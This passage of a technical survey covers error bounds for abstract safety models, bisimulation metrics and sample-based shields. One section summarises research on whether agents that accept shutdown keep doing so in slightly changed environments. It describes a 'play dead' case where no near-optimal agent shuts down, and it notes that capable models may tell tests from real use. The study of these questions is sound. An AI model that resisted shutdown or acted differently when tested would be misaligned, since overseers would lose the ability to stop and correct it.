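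The engineer's model of the ledge gives a three-step risk of 1 − 0.885³, or about 0.307. Suppose the robot moves from left to right with probability 0.4 and from right to left with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is unless it falls. The true three-step risks are then about 0.288 from the left and 0.310 from the right. These differ from the model's value by about 0.019 and 0.003, well within the permitted error of 0.045.

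The same proof works for the greatest risk and for any fixed policy that depends on the abstract state and the time step. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the time step are enough to minimise a finite-horizon risk. If a designer runs the safest abstract policy in the real system, the risk is at most β̂_T + Tη. This bound is at most 2Tη above the least possible risk, because β̂_T may exceed that risk by up to Tη.

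Certificates for an unlimited horizon also carry over, with an added error of η per step. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe stochastic barrier functions, which are non-negative functions that are at least 1 on unsafe states. If the expected value of a barrier function rises by at most c per step, the risk within T steps is at most the function's initial value plus cT. Let v be an inductive value function of the abstract model. If the concrete system takes the action that minimises the abstract expectation of v, the expected value of v∘α rises by at most η per step. The true T-step risk is therefore at most v(α(s)) + Tη.

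Model errors also accumulate in risk budgets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that statistical errors in a single estimated model compromise a shield's guarantee. If such a model has one-step error η, the true expected budget can rise by η at each step, so a shield with limit p guarantees only that the risk within T steps is at most p + Tη.

### A sharper bound by coupling

For large T, the bound Tη exceeds 1, which is the most two probabilities can differ. A coupling, which runs the two models together with shared randomness, gives a better bound.

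When the two models are in the same cell and take the same action, we define the shared probability of each next cell as the smaller of the probabilities the two models give it. The shared probabilities sum to one minus the total variation distance between the two rows, which is at least 1 − η. With probability equal to this sum, we draw one next cell in proportion to the shared probabilities and use it in both models. Otherwise, we draw a next cell for each model separately, in proportion to what remains of its row after subtracting the shared probabilities. Each model, viewed alone, still moves with its own transition probabilities.

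Now fix a policy that reads only the abstract history. As long as both runs have passed through the same cells, the policy makes the same choice in both, and the next cells agree with probability at least 1 − η. The runs therefore agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − η)^T. If they agree, either both fail or neither does, so the two risks differ by at most

1 − (1 − η)^T.

A policy that minimizes the risk may use details that the abstraction drops, but the same split applies at each step of the induction. Let eₙ be a bound on the difference between the least n-step risks. The shared part contributes at most (1 − η)eₙ to the next difference and the rest at most η, so we can take eₙ₊₁ = (1 − η)eₙ + η. With e₀ = 0, this gives eₙ = 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

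For η = 0.001 and T = 100, the simple bound is 0.1 and the sharper one is about 0.095. For T = 1,000, they are 1 and about 0.632. The two bounds are nearly equal when they are small enough to be useful. If the abstract risk within 100 steps is 0.02, the true risk may be as high as 0.115. To know the true risk to within 0.001, the designer needs an η of about 0.00001.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the sharper bound for Markov chains, for every event that depends on the labels of the first T steps. They also express it as a game in which a fair coin decides which of two models runs, and an observer who sees only the labels guesses which one it was. If the probabilities of such events differ by at most f between the models, the observer is right with probability at most (1 + f)/2. For η = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is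 about 0.548.

No smaller bound in terms of η and T holds for all systems. Bian and Abate show this with a chain that works like the machine from the first section, which fails with probability 0.01 at each step. A model in which the machine never fails has η = 0.01. The model's ten-step risk is 0 instead of about 0.096, so its error equals the bound, 1 − 0.99¹⁰. This happens because the errors at each step all have the same sign and no later step can undo them.

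The bound can be far too loose for a particular pair of states. The earlier states u and v have the same risk for every horizon, although the outcome is decided one step sooner from one than from the other. Their successors behave so differently that a bound based on one-step errors would need an ε of at least 1/2.

### Approximate bisimulation

An abstraction map compares a concrete state with an abstract one. Approximate probabilistic bisimulation compares any two states, through a relation R that pairs states with similar behaviour. Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced the best-known version in 2008. For Markov chains, a symmetric relation R is an ε-bisimulation if paired states s and t have the same labels and

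P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε for every set A of states,

where R(A) contains every state that R pairs with a member of A. If s can move into A, then t can move into a matching set with a probability that is lower by at most ε.

An approximate safety abstraction of a Markov chain is a special case of an ε-bisimulation. If we put the concrete and abstract states into one model, the relation that pairs each concrete state with its abstract state is an η-bisimulation, and Bian and Abate prove their bound for all ε-bisimulations. They note that the results extend to MDPs if the condition holds for every action. Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua (2011), in *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, define relaxed bisimulations directly for models with choices. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) extends the idea to continuous time.

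D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen used a weaker condition in 2012. It compares P(s, A) with P(t, A) only for closed sets A, which contain every state paired with one of their members. This condition doesn't bound the difference in risk between paired states, even over two steps. Bian and Abate give a counterexample. For ε = 0.01, it has 101 intermediate states, numbered 0 to 100. State k fails in the next step with probability k/100 and is otherwise safe. The relation pairs each intermediate state with its neighbours, whose failure probabilities differ from its own by 0.01. Any closed set that contains one intermediate state therefore contains all of them. Suppose s always leads to state 0 and t to state 100. The relation may pair s with t because both enter the set of intermediate states with probability 1, but the two-step risk is 0 from s and 1 from t.

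According to Spork and colleagues, the weaker condition preserves formulas of PCTL, the logic of probability thresholds, if they are ε-robust. A formula is ε-robust if changing a threshold by ε doesn't change which states satisfy the formula or any part of it. The counterexample is consistent with this result because any threshold a formula sets for the risk is within 0.01 of some intermediate state's risk, so the formula isn't ε-robust.

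The two conditions are equivalent if the relation is transitive. The states then fall into cells, the closed sets are unions of cells, and the weaker condition implies the stronger one.

| Relation | What it compares | Bound on the T-step risk |
|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation | all sets of states, with matching | 1 − (1 − ε)^T |
| closed-set version | closed sets only | none |
| closed-set version, transitive | unions of cells | 1 − (1 − ε)^T |
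| ε-perturbed bisimulation | the changes needed to make states exactly alike | 1 − (1 − ε)^T |

The last relation in the table, introduced by Spork and colleagues, pairs two chains if small changes to their transition probabilities can make them exactly bisimilar. The absolute changes in each row may sum to at most ε, which is a total variation distance of at most ε/2. Similarly, an approximate safety abstraction has a one-step error of at most η exactly when changing the system's transition probabilities by at most η in total variation, for each state and action, can make the abstract model an exact quotient of the system.

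This requirement is stricter than ε-bisimulation. For every positive ε up to 1/4, Spork and colleagues give two ε-bisimilar chains that cannot be made exactly alike by changing the transition probabilities in each row by a total of at most 1/4. Two systems can therefore have nearly the same finite-horizon risks without sharing an accurate quotient.

### Why a coarsest approximate abstraction may not exist

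Partition refinement finds the coarsest exact abstraction, but a coarsest approximate abstraction may not exist, because "within ε" is not a transitive relation. Suppose three states fail in the next step with probabilities 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 and are otherwise permanently safe, and states can be merged only if their failure probabilities differ by at most 0.01. The first two states can share a cell, or the last two, but not all three. The two resulting partitions have the same number of cells and neither is coarser than the other, so there is no coarsest one.

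Merging whole chains of neighbours would remove the ambiguity, but it could make the error large. Two states that are each within ε of a third are within 2ε of each other. Each further link adds at most ε, so states at opposite ends of a chain of 100 links can differ by as much as 100ε. In the list of 101 intermediate states, merging the chain would put a state that never fails into the same cell as one that always fails.

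Anwer and colleagues nevertheless build their canonical quotient by merging states connected by such chains. Their bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) on the loss of discounted value does not hold for every policy that treats all states in such a class alike. Suppose there are 101 states, numbered from 0 to 100, and state k offers two actions, one with a reward of k/100 and the other with a reward of 1 − k/100, after which the run ends. Neighbouring states are at distance 0.01, so chaining with ε = 0.01 merges all 101. A deterministic policy that chooses the same action in every state loses a reward of 1 at one end of the list, but the bound for γ = 0.9 is only 0.2. The bound requires every two states in a class to be close, which chaining does not ensure.

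The lack of transitivity also makes computation harder. An algorithm can find the largest ε-bisimulation of a chain with n states in time proportional to n⁷, but Spork and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some transitive ε-bisimulation relates two given chains. Checking a proposed partition takes only polynomial time, so a designer with a guess about which states are similar can still verify it.

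### Gridding a continuous system

For a continuous system, the designer usually divides the state space into a grid of cells and chooses one representative point in each. The one-step error then depends on how quickly the transition probabilities change with the state. Let f(s, t) be the probability density of moving from s to t. Suppose f changes by at most K times the distance when s moves, where K is called a Lipschitz constant. For a bounded state space of volume V and cells of diameter at most w, Bian and Abate's theorem gives

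η ≤ KVw/2.

This follows because the total variation distance is half the integral of the absolute difference between two densities, and that difference is at most Kw everywhere. Over T steps, the error in the risk is at most TKVw/2. If a single unsafe cell represents everything outside a safe region of volume V, the bound becomes TKVw, because the whole safe region may lose probability to the unsafe cell.

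Bian and Abate test their method on a weather model in which rain depends on the previous day's rain and on a humidity between 0 and 1. With 1,000 humidity cells for each kind of day, the abstract probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three is 0.365437. The exact value is 0.365845, so the error is about 0.0004. They state a bound of 0.003, based on a one-step error of 0.001, but their theorem for this grid gives a one-step error of 0.002 and so a bound of 0.006.

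The Lipschitz bound can require a much finer grid than necessary. In an example from Laurenti and Lahijanian, a position on a line changes at each step by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the safe region runs from −1 to 1. The Lipschitz constant is about 24.2. With 200 cells of width 0.01 and representatives at their midpoints, no point is more than 0.005 from its representative, so the bound on η is 24.2 × 2 × 0.005, or about 0.24. The exact distance between the normal distributions for two points 0.005 apart is only about 0.02. Over ten steps, the exact distance limits the error to 0.2, while the Lipschitz bound gives no information. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 over ten steps takes about 4,000 cells with the exact distance and about 48,000 with the Lipschitz bound.

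Laurenti and Lahijanian instead apply barrier functions to this system. For starting points within 0.25 of the centre, a degree-four polynomial guarantees a probability of at least 0.8275 of staying safe for ten steps, or a risk of at most 0.1725. The function that is 1 outside the safe region and 0 inside gives no useful bound, because a run at the edge leaves in one step with probability about 1/2, and the method adds this increase for each of the ten steps. The true risk is below 0.02, since a symmetric random walk is at most twice as likely to pass a given level within ten steps as to end beyond it. The polynomial gives a better guarantee than the 200-cell grid but a worse one than the 4,000-cell grid.

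A grid with 4,000 cells per dimension has 16 million cells in two dimensions and 64 billion in three. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar, 2015) reduces the memory needed when each variable depends on only a few others, as in a row of masses connected by springs. The method divides each variable's range separately and stores each variable's transition probabilities instead of one large table. In the paper's experiments, it handled more than twice as many dimensions as methods that store the whole table.

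If the designer also wants to limit a cost, the grid may need further coordinates. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) minimises cost only over safe runs, because ordinary formulations can favour a controller whose unsafe runs have low cost. The policies must depend on the cost accumulated so far, so the paper grids that cost and the actions along with the state, and bounds the resulting error in safety.

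The calculation so far assumes that the grid fits the boundary of the safe region. If the boundary runs through a cell, that cell contains both safe and unsafe states, and its label is wrong for some of them. Let D be the set of mislabelled states and M the largest value of the transition density. A run that starts outside D enters it within T steps with probability at most

T × M × (volume of D),

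and the wrong labels can affect the result only if it does. In the example, M is about 4. If the boundary at each end crosses a cell of width 0.0005, D has length at most 0.001, and the extra error over ten steps is at most 0.04, four times the error from the grid itself. The designer can also label every boundary cell unsafe, as Bacci and Parker do with their boxes, so that this error only makes the computed risk too high.

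### Discounted risk and bisimulation metrics

With a discount factor γ below 1, the error has a bound even without a time limit. Let e be the largest difference between the true and abstract discounted risks. One step of the earlier induction, with the discount included, gives e ≤ γ(e + η), and therefore

e ≤ γη / (1 − γ).

The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the expected number of steps that a run completes before the independent clock from the first section stops it, so the bound is the finite-horizon bound Tη with T replaced by this expected number. For η = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.099. The sharper recursion gives γη / (1 − γ + γη), which is about 0.090 for the same values, and the machine that fails with probability η attains this sharper bound.

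In reinforcement learning, the corresponding result for rewards is the simulation lemma, which usually includes one term for errors in the reward and another for errors in the transition probabilities. If the reward can be as high as 1 at every step, the total discounted reward can reach 1/(1 − γ), so the bound for transition errors grows to γη/(1 − γ)². The bound for risk doesn't have the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a run can fail for the first time only once.

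Bisimulation metrics refine the one-step error by taking into account how different the successors are. Anwer and colleagues trace their use in MDPs to Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, whose metric combines differences in immediate reward with a Wasserstein distance between next states. For discounted risk, one can define the distance d(s, t) as 1 if exactly one of the states is unsafe, 0 if both are, and otherwise

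d(s, t) = γ max over a of W(P(s, a), P(t, a)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance computed with d itself. The definition is circular, but for γ below 1 it has a unique solution. The discounted risks of s and t then differ by at most d(s, t).

For example, suppose s always leads to a state that fails in the next step with probability 0.10, and t to one that fails with probability 0.11. If either successor does not fail in that step, it stays safe forever. If the successors are in different cells, the total variation distance between the rows of s and t is 1. For γ = 0.99, the distance d between the successors is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so d(s, t) = 0.99 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0098. The distance d(s, t) exactly equals the difference between the discounted risks of s and t.

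Without discounting, such a metric can still give a correct but useless bound. For the machine that fails with probability 0.01 and the model in which it never fails, the undiscounted distance satisfies d = 0.01 + 0.99d, so d = 1. The risks of ever failing are 1 and 0, so they also differ by 1, even though η is only 0.01.

Discounting understates late failures, so it can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy fails with probability 0.02 in the first step and is always safe afterwards, while another fails with probability 0.0001 at every step. For γ = 0.99, their discounted risks are about 0.0198 and 0.0098, so a designer who minimises discounted risk chooses the second policy, even though it is certain to fail eventually.

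## Unbounded safety and graph-preserving abstractions

Over an unlimited horizon, the earlier machine that fails with probability 0.01 at each step has a risk of 1, but the model in which it never fails has a risk of 0. The two risks differ by 1 for any positive failure probability ε per step, although the one-step error η is only ε. Therefore, no useful bound on the error in the unbounded risk can depend on η alone. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses essentially the same pair of Markov chains to show that long-run probabilities can jump when transition probabilities change slightly.

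For a fixed policy, the risk within n steps is a continuous function of the transition probabilities, and it rises to the unbounded risk in the limit as n grows. A small enough change to the model therefore can't lower the unbounded risk much, but it can raise it a lot. A system that differs very slightly from its model may thus be far more dangerous than the model.

### Models with the same graph

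The two models in this example have different graphs, because failure is possible in only one of them. An abstract model is graph-preserving if, for every safe state s, enabled action a and abstract state ξ′, the modelled probability P̂(α(s), a, ξ′) is positive exactly when a can take the system from s into the cell of ξ′.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a robust MDP graph-preserving if it has the same graph whatever the adversary chooses. In their setting, the sets of distributions contain the true ones, so the system has this graph too. A failure probability between 0.001 and 0.01 satisfies the condition, but one between 0 and 0.01 does not, because the adversary can make failure impossible.

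"Graph-preserving" has the same meaning for parametric Markov chains, whose transition probabilities are formulas with unknown parameters. If a state moves to failure with probability x and to safety with probability 1 − x, the range of all x strictly between 0 and 1 is graph-preserving, but a range that also includes 0 or 1 isn't. The first range allows x to be arbitrarily close to 0, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rule out in their result for unbounded safety by also requiring a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

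### The hitting-time bound

If a model preserves the graph, its error in the risk is at most the one-step error times the expected number of steps until the outcome is certain. The following proof for a single abstract model adapts Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' argument for robust MDPs.

Fix a policy that chooses its action from the current abstract state, which includes the automaton's memory state if the safety formula needs one. Let C be the set of abstract states from which no path in the model's graph under this policy leads to an unsafe state. A run that enters C never leaves it, so C is a closed region and the run stays safe forever. A run is decided once it is unsafe or in C. The hitting time τ is the number of steps until the run is decided, and h is its expected value in the abstract model. In a finite model h is finite, because every undecided state has a path to an unsafe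 one.

The system has the same graph, so a concrete run that enters a cell of C can't leave C either. The same abstract states are therefore decided in both models, with the same outcome.

Now couple the two runs as in the finite-horizon proof, so that at each step they move to the same cell with probability at least 1 − η, provided they have agreed so far. If they agree up to time τ, either both are unsafe or both are permanently safe, and later mismatches make no difference. The outcomes can differ only if the first mismatch happens while the run is still undecided. For step t + 1, the probability of this is at most η Pr(τ > t). Summing over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives

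|true risk − abstract risk| ≤ η Σ Pr(τ > t) = ηh.

The last step holds because the expected value of a random non-negative integer is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on. The result is the finite-horizon bound Tη with the expected hitting time in place of T.

In the warehouse, for example, the long route leaves the robot in the aisle with probability 0.4, so a robot that always takes it needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, steps on average to reach the depot or fall. If the probability of a fall is 0.04 in the model instead of 0.03, and the probability of reaching the depot is 0.01 lower, then η = 0.01 and the bound is about 0.017. The model's risk is 0.04/0.6, or about 0.067, and the true risk is 0.05, so the error equals the bound.

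A designer needs the hitting time of only one policy to bound the least risk from above. If the system follows a safest deterministic policy of the abstract model, its risk is at most β̂ + ηh, where h is that policy's hitting time. The true risk value β is the least risk, so it is also at most β̂ + ηh.

The proof also works for robust MDPs, because every choice by the adversary gives the same graph and so the same closed regions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also allow policies that depend on details within a cell. To compare such a policy in the system and in the learned model, they divide each learned cell probability among the members of the cell in the system's true proportions. This doesn't increase the total variation distance, so the one-step error is still at most η.

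No single bound on hitting time holds for every policy. Suppose a robot can either wait, which is harmless, or cross a ledge. If it crosses with probability δ at each step, it takes 1/δ steps on average to start crossing, and δ can be arbitrarily small. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore consider only deterministic policies that depend on the state and the automaton's memory, and policies that pick one of these at random at the start and then keep to it. In a finite MDP with a well-behaved undiscounted reward, if a best safe policy exists, the agent can do equally well by choosing at random between at most two of these deterministic policies.

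### Missing and superfluous transitions

The proof requires only that every transition possible in the system is also possible in the model, which is one direction of graph preservation. This keeps concrete runs from leaving C. Extra transitions in the model can make C smaller and the hitting time longer, but the bound remains correct.

Suppose a machine finishes its job safely with probability 0.1 at each step, otherwise continues, and never fails. A model of it adds a failure probability of 0.0001 per step and lowers the probability of continuing by the same amount. The model's risk is 0.0001/0.1001, or about 0.001. Its expected hitting time is about 10 and η is 0.0001, so the error bound is also about 0.001, which is correct.

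Now suppose the machine fails with probability 0.0001 per step, but the model omits this transition. The model has no path to failure, so every run is decided at the start and h = 0. The calculated bound is then 0, although the true risk is about 0.001. The error is small only because the machine soon finishes its job. If it ran forever, the true risk would be 1, and the calculated bound would still be 0. The system's own hitting time would give a correct bound in both cases, but a designer who doesn't know about the transition can't calculate that time.

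If the one-step error η is below the smallest positive probability with which any state moves to any cell, the model must include every possible transition, because omitting one would cause an error larger than η. For the state that fails with probability ε, this condition requires η to be below ε.

A robust MDP whose sets contain the true distributions can't miss a transition either, since the adversary can always choose the true distributions. The safety guarantee of the 2026 shield therefore doesn't require graph preservation. However, superfluous transitions can make the shield too cautious. Suppose a safe state's only action always returns to that state, but the learned set allows a failure probability of up to 0.001 per step. The state's worst-case risk is then 1, and the shield may forbid harmless actions that lead there.

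### Why the bound can still be large

Graph preservation makes the bound finite, but not necessarily small. Suppose a state moves to an unsafe state with probability ε, moves to a permanently safe state with probability ε, and otherwise stays where it is. A model with the same graph gives these two moves probabilities 1.98ε and 0.02ε instead. The true risk is 0.5 and the model's risk is 0.99. The one-step error is 0.98ε and the expected hitting time is 1/(2ε) in both models, so the bound is 0.49, which equals the difference between the two risks. As ε shrinks, the one-step error approaches zero but the error in the risk stays at 0.49.

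The designer therefore needs a bound on the expected hitting time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a general bound of N/pᴺ, where N is the number of pairs of an MDP state and an automaton state, and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability over all the adversary's choices. From every undecided state, some path of at most N steps leads to a decided state, and a run follows this path with probability at least pᴺ. Each block of N steps thus decides the run with probability at least pᴺ, so the expected number of blocks is at most 1/pᴺ and the expected number of steps is at most N/pᴺ.

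This limit can be extremely loose. The example has three states, and an automaton that records whether a failure has occurred has two, so N = 3 × 2 = 6. For ε = 0.001, the smallest probability p is 0.00002 and N/pᴺ is about 9.4 × 10²⁸, but the run is decided after 500 steps on average.

In other systems, the hitting time grows exponentially with the number of states. If a run needs ten heads in a row before it is decided, and every tail sends it back to the beginning, it takes 2,046 tosses of a fair coin on average. If it needs twenty, it takes more than two million.

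The paper's main text and its appendix define p differently. The definition above comes from the appendix, and the proof relies on it. The main text multiplies the smallest transition probability in the system by the smallest in the learned model and divides by the smallest in the true quotient. The two definitions agree if the abstraction merges no states, but otherwise the main text's value can be too large.

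For example, suppose an action leads to one cell with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, and has probability 0.01 of reaching a particular state in the first cell. The learned set allows the first cell's probability to fall to 0.5 but keeps the second's at 0.1 or more. The probability of reaching that state can then be as low as 0.5 × 0.01/0.9, or about 0.0056. If no other transition is less likely, the main text's formula gives 0.01 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.01.

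The hitting time matters for the shield's reward guarantee when rewards are undiscounted. Let H be a limit on the expected hitting time of all the policies considered. A policy with a risk of at most p₀ in the system may have a worst-case risk of up to p₀ + ηH in the learned model, so a shield with limit p₀ may reject it. Suppose another policy has a worst-case risk of at most p₀ − κ. If the agent follows this cautious policy with probability

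r = ηH / (κ + ηH)

and the original one otherwise, the mixture stays within the limit. With η = 0.001, H = 1.67 and κ = 0.02, r is about 0.077, so the agent gives up little. With a hitting-time limit of 10²⁸, r is practically 1, and the theorem says almost nothing about the reward.

The theorem for discounted rewards doesn't assume equal graphs, but its bound contains the largest difference between the learned and true worst-case risk values. This difference is 1 for the harmless state that the learned set allows to fail, so discounting the reward doesn't remove the discontinuity in the safety constraint.

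### Bounds on probability ratios

In the example with risks of 0.5 and 0.99, the model's one-step error is small in absolute terms, but the model gives the safe exit only a fiftieth of its true probability. Chatterjee's bound uses the ratios between corresponding probabilities. The ratio distance ρ between two models with the same graph is the smallest number for which every transition probability in either model is at most 1 + ρ times its counterpart in the other. If the models have m states, the probabilities of meeting an objective differ by at most

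(1 + ρ)²ᵐ − 1.

This holds for optimal probabilities in MDPs and values of two-player games under all parity objectives. These objectives include avoiding unsafe states and visiting a charging station infinitely often.

The proof uses a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell for the probability that a chain leaves a set of m states at a particular point. The formula is a quotient of two sums of nonnegative terms. Each term is a product of transition probabilities, one for each state in the set. If every probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + ρ, each sum changes by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)ᵐ, and the quotient by a factor of at most (1 + ρ)²ᵐ. For a single state with an unsafe exit of probability u and a safe exit of probability v, the probability of leaving through the unsafe exit is u/(u + v).

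Chatterjee first proves the bound for discounted objectives, extending a result by Solan, and then lets the discount factors approach 1. The bound still holds in the limit because it doesn't contain a discount factor, whereas the earlier bound γη/(1 − γ) grows to infinity.

Three examples illustrate that neither the ratio bound nor the hitting-time bound is always better. In the last example, a robot starts in the middle of a row of 201 positions and moves one position left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. One end is unsafe and the other is permanently safe.

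| System | Model | Error in the risk | Hitting-time bound | Ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exits ε and ε | exits 1.98ε and 0.02ε | 0.49 | 0.49 | above 1 |
| exits ε and ε | exits 1.01ε and 0.99ε | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| steps 0.5 and 0.5 | steps 0.5001 and 0.4999 | 0.01 | about 1 | 0.084 |

The robot takes 10,000 steps on average to reach an end, so even a one-step error of 0.0001 makes the hitting-time bound useless. The expected hitting time of such a walk grows with the square of the number of positions, while the ratio bound, for small errors, grows only in proportion to the number of states. Chatterjee uses a chain with a final state at each end to show that this proportional growth is unavoidable.

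Chatterjee also converts absolute errors into ratios by dividing the largest difference between two transition probabilities by the smallest positive probability in one of the models. This works only if the smallest probability is taken over both models. In the first row of the table, ρ is 49, but dividing 0.98ε by the system's smallest probability, ε, gives only 0.98.

Another of Chatterjee's theorems gives the accuracy an MDP model needs for its best deterministic memoryless policies to remain nearly optimal in the system. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.01 and an acceptable loss of 0.1, every transition probability must be correct to within about 0.000012.

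These results all require equal graphs. Chatterjee considers this realistic in many cases, because designers typically know which variables an action can change and lack only the exact probabilities. That is plausible for a machine's normal operation, but less so for rare failures, which a designer can easily leave off a list of possible effects.

### Merging states when the probabilities are uncertain

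Small errors in a model can also make it unsafe to merge states that look identical. Suppose two states in the model both loop forever and have the same labels and actions, so an exact abstraction merges them. If one actually fails with probability ε > 0 at each step and the other never fails, their true probabilities of eventually failing are 1 and 0. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which merged states remain similar after small changes to the transition probabilities.

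One distance between two states of a chain is the smallest achievable probability, over all couplings of a run from each state, that the runs' labels ever differ. This distance is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar, and it is at least the difference between the states' risks.

In one of their examples, two people toss coins until each gets tails. One coin is fair and the other lands on tails with probability 0.5 + ε. The distance is ε/(0.5 + ε), which is 0.2 for ε = 1/8 and approaches 0 as ε does. But for the two looping states, the distance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one of them can fail.

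The distance also jumps to 1 when a fair coin and one slightly biased toward tails are tossed forever, even though both chains have the same graph. If each tail adds a point and each head subtracts one, the fair coin's total reaches ever higher and ever lower values, while the biased coin's total eventually grows without limit. This is compatible with Chatterjee's theorem because an automaton with finitely many memory states can't track such a total.

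Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if some coupling keeps the labels equal and, with probability 1, eventually brings both runs to the same state. They prove that the distance between such states stays close to 0 after any sufficiently small change, even one that adds transitions. This is because the runs are very likely to meet within some fixed number of steps, and a small enough change has little effect over that many steps. Once the runs have met, they can stay together. Runs from two separate looping states never meet, so those states are not robustly bisimilar.

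This result compares the two states with each other, not each state before and after the model changes. If both lead to the same looping state, they are robustly bisimilar. If that looping state actually fails with a tiny probability, both risks jump from 0 to 1. Robust bisimilarity therefore justifies merging the two states, but not omitting the small failure probability from the model.

The algorithm for finding robustly bisimilar states starts from ordinary bisimilarity and repeatedly removes pairs that have no path to a common state. In the worst case, its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states. Fatmi and colleagues added it to the model checker PRISM and tried it on standard benchmarks.

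In most of the benchmark families, requiring robustness didn't change the reduced model, but in others it made it much larger. For a communication protocol with 5,192 states, ordinary bisimilarity left 16 states and the robust version left 2,765. For a model of an anonymity protocol with 111,294 states, they left 81 and 38,770, and the robust calculation took about 49 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. In every benchmark that Fatmi and colleagues checked, the distance between bisimilar states that failed their condition was discontinuous. They conjecture that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

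### Whether agents still shut down after a small change

Developers usually test an AI agent in one environment and deploy it in another. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one MDP still doesn't resist it in a similar MDP. The paper represents shutdown by a set of states that the agent can't leave. Reaching this set is desired, whereas in the earlier examples reaching a final state could mean failure.

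Some of Gunter and colleagues' results concern agents that nearly maximise a known discounted reward. Suppose that in the original MDP every policy within ε of the best value shuts down within N steps on average, from any starting state. They prove that in every sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the best value shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric that includes rewards, and the theorem requires that no other state in the new MDP be too similar to a shutdown state.

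Without this requirement the result is false, because an agent may "play dead". Suppose the new MDP contains a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that one action there earns a tiny reward and returns the agent to a valuable state with a tiny probability δ. Every transition that led to shutdown now leads to this state. The two MDPs are very close in the metric, because it discounts the future and so barely distinguishes staying forever from leaving with probability δ at each step. But no nearly optimal policy in the new MDP ever shuts down.

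Gunter and colleagues also consider a fixed policy, such as a language model. The actions are the pieces of text the model can produce, and the states include the numerical vectors that represent its input. Since a language model gives almost every output a positive probability, they study the probability of ever shutting down rather than requiring shutdown to be certain. They prove that a small change can't suddenly lower this probability but can suddenly raise it. The risk of failure can also jump only upwards, but for shutdown an upward jump is favourable.

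They also bound how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown but has not yet done so. If there are k shutdown states, the decrease per unit of change is less than

k × 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)),

provided the change is small enough. The quantity 1/(1 − λ) plays the role of a hitting time, since λ is close to 1 when agents remain in these states for a long time. For λ = 0.99 and a single shutdown state, the limit is 100 × 101 = 10,100, so a change of one millionth can lower the probability of shutdown by about 0.01 at most. The size of the change is the sum of all changes in transition probabilities, plus a term for how far the input vectors have moved and how strongly the policy reacts to such movements.

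Eventual shutdown is a weak form of safety. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step is a tiny change, but it makes any agent shut down within a million steps on average. Gunter and colleagues don't consider this adequate, and they note that an agent may resist shutdown or do harm before it stops. They also warn that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to be useful. For language models, this problem may grow with capability, because a more capable model can better distinguish tests from real use, and its internal representations of the two will then be further apart.

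## Abstract models estimated from samples

The error bounds in the last two sections depend on the one-step error η between the abstract model and the true quotient. An engineer who estimates the quotient's probabilities from samples can't calculate η, because the true probabilities are unknown. But the engineer can use the samples to construct a set of models that contains the true quotient with a stated confidence. If the abstraction is exact, a shield that is safe for every model in the set is safe in the system with the same confidence.

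### Point estimates and confidence sets

A point estimate assigns a single probability to each transition, usually the observed frequency, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Any error in it carries over to the safety claim. In the warehouse, the long route leads to a fall with probability 0.03. If an engineer tries it 100 times, the probability of seeing at most one fall is about 0.19. In that case, the engineer estimates the chance of a fall as 0.01 or less. If the other frequencies are accurate, the estimated risk of the long route is at most 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017, while the true risk is 0.05. A shield based on this estimate would accept a limit of 0.02, which no policy can meet.

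Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk makes the problem worse, because actions that were lucky in the sample are more likely to be chosen. Suppose ten routes each fail with probability 0.05 and the engineer tries each 100 times. With probability about 0.72, at least one route fails at most twice, so the lowest estimated risk is 0.02 or less.

A confidence set contains every distribution that is reasonably compatible with the data, and the shield limits risk under the worst of them. If the set contains the true distribution, the risk limit holds. In that case, sampling error makes the set wider and the shield stricter, which reduces the agent's reward or freedom of action but not its safety. The limit may fail if the set misses the true distribution, and the designer chooses in advance how likely a miss may be.

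### From samples to a robust MDP

To build a shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every abstract state, compute an interval for each transition probability, and solve the resulting robust MDP to obtain a certificate.

The intervals are Clopper-Pearson intervals. Suppose k of n samples follow a particular transition, and the interval may miss the true probability with chance at most τ. The lower limit is the probability at which k or more such samples would occur with chance τ/2. The upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer would occur with chance τ/2. If k = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k = n, the upper limit is 1. In other cases, software computes the limits as quantiles of beta distributions:

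lower limit = the τ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

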